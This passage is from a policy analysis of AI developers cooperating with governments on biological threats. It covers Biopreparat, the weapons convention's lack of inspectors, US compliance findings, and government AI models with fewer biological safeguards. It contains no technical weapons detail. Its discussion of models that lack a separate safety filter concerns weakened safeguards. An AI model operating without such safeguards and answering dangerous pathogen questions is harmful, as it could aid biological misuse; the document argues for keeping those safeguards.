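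A Belfer Center report recommends creating a reserve of private companies that the government could call on in an emergency. The companies would provide computing power, drug design and manufacturing, much as airlines commit aircraft to the military under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. The report also recommends turning FELIX, an American intelligence research programme that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service. That service would need a reference library covering laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens, and AI tools that can recognise biological agents designed by AI.

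The public evidence for cooperation is therefore strongest where developers help governments to understand the risk. Faster vaccines and reliable tracing would probably save more lives in an outbreak, but they have mostly been promised, not delivered. Classified projects may have achieved more, but outsiders cannot verify this.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, shortly after setting up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people and was the main cover for the largest known biological weapons programme. Managers hid this purpose from most of the scientists by dividing up the work and giving them cover stories.

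Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed.

The programme was also dangerous to Soviet citizens. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat.

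This history is a good reason not to assume that state involvement makes biology safer. It also shows how a developer whose model runs in a classified laboratory could sincerely describe the work as biodefence and be wrong. A company that cannot read its customer's requests sees none of the work, whereas a Biopreparat scientist at least saw one part of the project.

AI could also make a secret programme easier to hide if it reduced the number of people involved. If each employee had a 0.1% chance of exposing the programme in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year is about 63% with 1,000 employees and under 10% with 100. The real chance per person must be much lower, since Biopreparat kept its secret for about 15 years with far more staff. People still have to do most of the laboratory work, so this worry is more about future automation than today's models.

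The comparison between Biopreparat and the United States has limits. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and American officials face courts, a free press and a Congress that controls their budget. There is no good public evidence that the country has an offensive programme today. Biopreparat shows that secrecy can hide such a programme, which is a reason to insist on outside review of classified biology, but it is not evidence that American biodefence is hiding one.

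### A treaty without inspectors

The Convention does little to help outsiders tell the two apart. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that it has no independent inspection body. Members have made a political commitment to submit annual declarations about their biodefence work, but nobody checks the declarations.

The treaty on chemical weapons, unlike the one on biological weapons, provides for international inspections. China declared in 1997 that it had once had a small offensive chemical programme and had dismantled it. Inspectors have since carried out more than 500 inspections to verify this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. American allegations about Chinese chemical weapons have become milder in recent years, though the inspections may not be the only reason. No one can offer China's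 critics comparable evidence about biological weapons.

Biological weapons are hard to inspect for because a vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use much the same equipment. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies. The wish to protect defensive work therefore helped leave the treaty without a way to detect weapons programmes.

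A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaching it can complain to the UN Security Council. According to Wikipedia's article on the Convention, only Russia has done so, in 2022, when it promoted a debunked theory about biological weapons in Ukraine. The Council declined to investigate. A UN working group on strengthening the Convention is due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December 2026.

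### What the United States says about other states

Without inspectors, governments rely on intelligence. In April 2025 the US State Department (2025) published its assessment of how well countries kept to arms control treaties in 2024. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) and The Washington Times (2025) reported the department's findings on North Korea and China.

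| Country | American finding | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | It maintains an offensive programme and is violating the Convention | A definite judgement |
| North Korea | It has a dedicated national offensive programme | A definite judgement |
| China | Its military does biological and toxin research with potential military applications, and uses AI in the work | A concern about possible uses |
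| Iran | Its dual-use research and its capacity to produce toxins raise doubts about compliance | A concern, since permitted and prohibited work are hard to tell apart |

The department believes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and deploy biological weapons. Its public evidence is mostly indirect. Russia is renovating a military institute that once turned viruses into weapons, has never disclosed its military sites in its declarations, and repeatedly reports "nothing new to declare". A country with a secretive but innocent biodefence programme might do some of the same things. The department presumably also has classified evidence.

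The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 edition of these annual assessments for requiring readers to take too much on trust, although its concerns were mainly nuclear. American intelligence has also made serious errors about biological weapons, underestimating the Soviet programme for years and wrongly concluding in 2002 that Iraq had an active one.

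If the findings on Russia and North Korea are right, democracies have a strong reason to invest in vaccines, detection and attribution. The finding on China suggests that a military can apply AI to this research without an American developer's consent. Neither point shows that wider military use of Claude or ChatGPT would make a biological attack less likely.

### Defensive research that looks offensive

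To defend against a biological weapon, scientists have to know something about how it would work. A government that can protect its own soldiers from a disease is also better placed to use that disease against others. A rival that sees only the vaccine programme cannot be sure whether it is meant for defence or attack.

The United States has itself caused this kind of suspicion. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomb, without any live agent, and that the Pentagon had built a small plant to find out how easily terrorists could build one. Officials said both projects were defensive. Critics replied that the Convention allows biological agents for protective purposes but does not make the same exception for weapons designed to deliver them. If Russia had built the same bomb, American analysts would probably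 have treated it as evidence of a weapons programme.

Open public health work can also attract suspicion. Russia based its 2022 accusations on Ukrainian laboratories that the Pentagon had helped to fund. It might have made the same claims whoever had paid, but they would have seemed less plausible if the money had come from a health ministry. A developer that wants to help detect outbreaks abroad can similarly choose whether to work with a defence agency or a health ministry.

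AI could make the problem worse. The Belfer Center proposes a public-private institute with its own computing power to develop advanced biological AI and support "continuous threat characterization", which means studying what a pathogen could do before anyone uses it. This research might give doctors more time to prepare. It could also produce a list of dangers nobody had thought of, and a foreign government would struggle to tell the research from early weapons work. The institute would have built-in safety measures, but these would do little to reassure a rival that could not inspect them.

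The same report recommends talks with China on the spread of dangerous AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on earlier talks about nuclear terrorism. Such talks would be most useful if each side also described its defensive work. Governments can publish much about disease monitoring and vaccine production without revealing the gaps in their defences. Developers can ask for that openness as a condition of working with them.

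### Government models with fewer restrictions

Cooperation could also raise the risk if it gives government users a model without the usual biological safeguards. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, it said they refuse less often when handling classified material.

The records of the two court cases suggest that Claude Gov also lacked the separate filter that protects the public version and relied on refusals trained into the model. Refusals alone are weaker protection, because a filter can catch a dangerous answer when the model fails to refuse. But neither court was examining biology, and it remains unclear how Claude Gov responded to detailed questions about pathogens. The position at other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, is no clearer.

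Fewer restrictions are sometimes justified. A vaccine laboratory may need answers that a developer rightly withholds from the public, and its staff have passed security checks. But they also have the skills and equipment to misuse what they learn, and the FBI's suspect in the anthrax case worked in such a laboratory.

Making exceptions only for particular teams would limit this danger. The government can also record what each team asks and have cleared reviewers from outside the laboratory read the records, which the company cannot see. These reviewers would still work for the state, so they would be a better check on a rogue scientist than on a government that had decided to break the Convention.

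### Which cooperation each argument supports

Threat sharing, biodefence and general military use are separate activities, and the arguments about biological risk apply to them very differently.

| Argument | Threat sharing | Biodefence | General military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and governments each see part of a threat | Strong support | Some support | Little support, except for intelligence on weapons programmes |
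| Detection, treatment and tracing limit the harm | Some support | Strong support | Very little support |
| Secrecy can hide weapons research | Little objection | A reason for outside review | Little objection unless the work includes biology |
| Defensive work can alarm rivals | Little objection | A reason for openness and civilian leadership | A wider objection, about military power in general |
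| Government models may have weaker safeguards | Little objection | A reason to approve each team separately | A reason to keep biological safeguards on |

Threat sharing is the easiest form of cooperation to justify, because a company can report a suspicious user without giving anyone a more capable model. Its main danger is to innocent scientists. A researcher mistakenly reported to an intelligence agency could lose a visa or a career, which is far worse than the time lost to a mistaken refusal. Developers therefore need a high standard of evidence before naming people, and governments need to treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

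Biodefence has larger potential benefits and larger risks. The risks are lowest for monitoring wastewater, making vaccines and running clinical trials, where the results can be public and a health agency can take the lead. They are highest for secret research into what new pathogens might do. A developer could reasonably refuse to help with the secret research while supporting the other work, even if the same department asked for both.

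The biological argument is weakest for general military use. Its best version is that intelligence analysts could use a model to find a hidden weapons programme, which they have failed to do before. That is a reason to give those analysts a model, but not to use one for target selection or drones. Deterring states from biological attacks is also a weak reason, because the United States already has enough military power to punish any attacker it could identify, and a faster targeting system would not help identify one.

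Military contracts can both help and hinder biodefence work. A company can start a biodefence project sooner if it already has staff with security clearances and access to classified networks, and military contracts are one way to get both. But a dispute over one contract can disrupt unrelated work, as it did at the health and nuclear security agencies that stopped using Claude. Separate agreements with those agencies would make it easier to continue biodefence work while a developer and the Pentagon argue about something else.

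The objections to biodefence do not automatically apply to other military work. Using a model to schedule aircraft repairs, for example, involves no secret research on pathogens. It also requires no advanced help with virology, so a general military contract gives a developer no good reason to switch off its biological safeguards.
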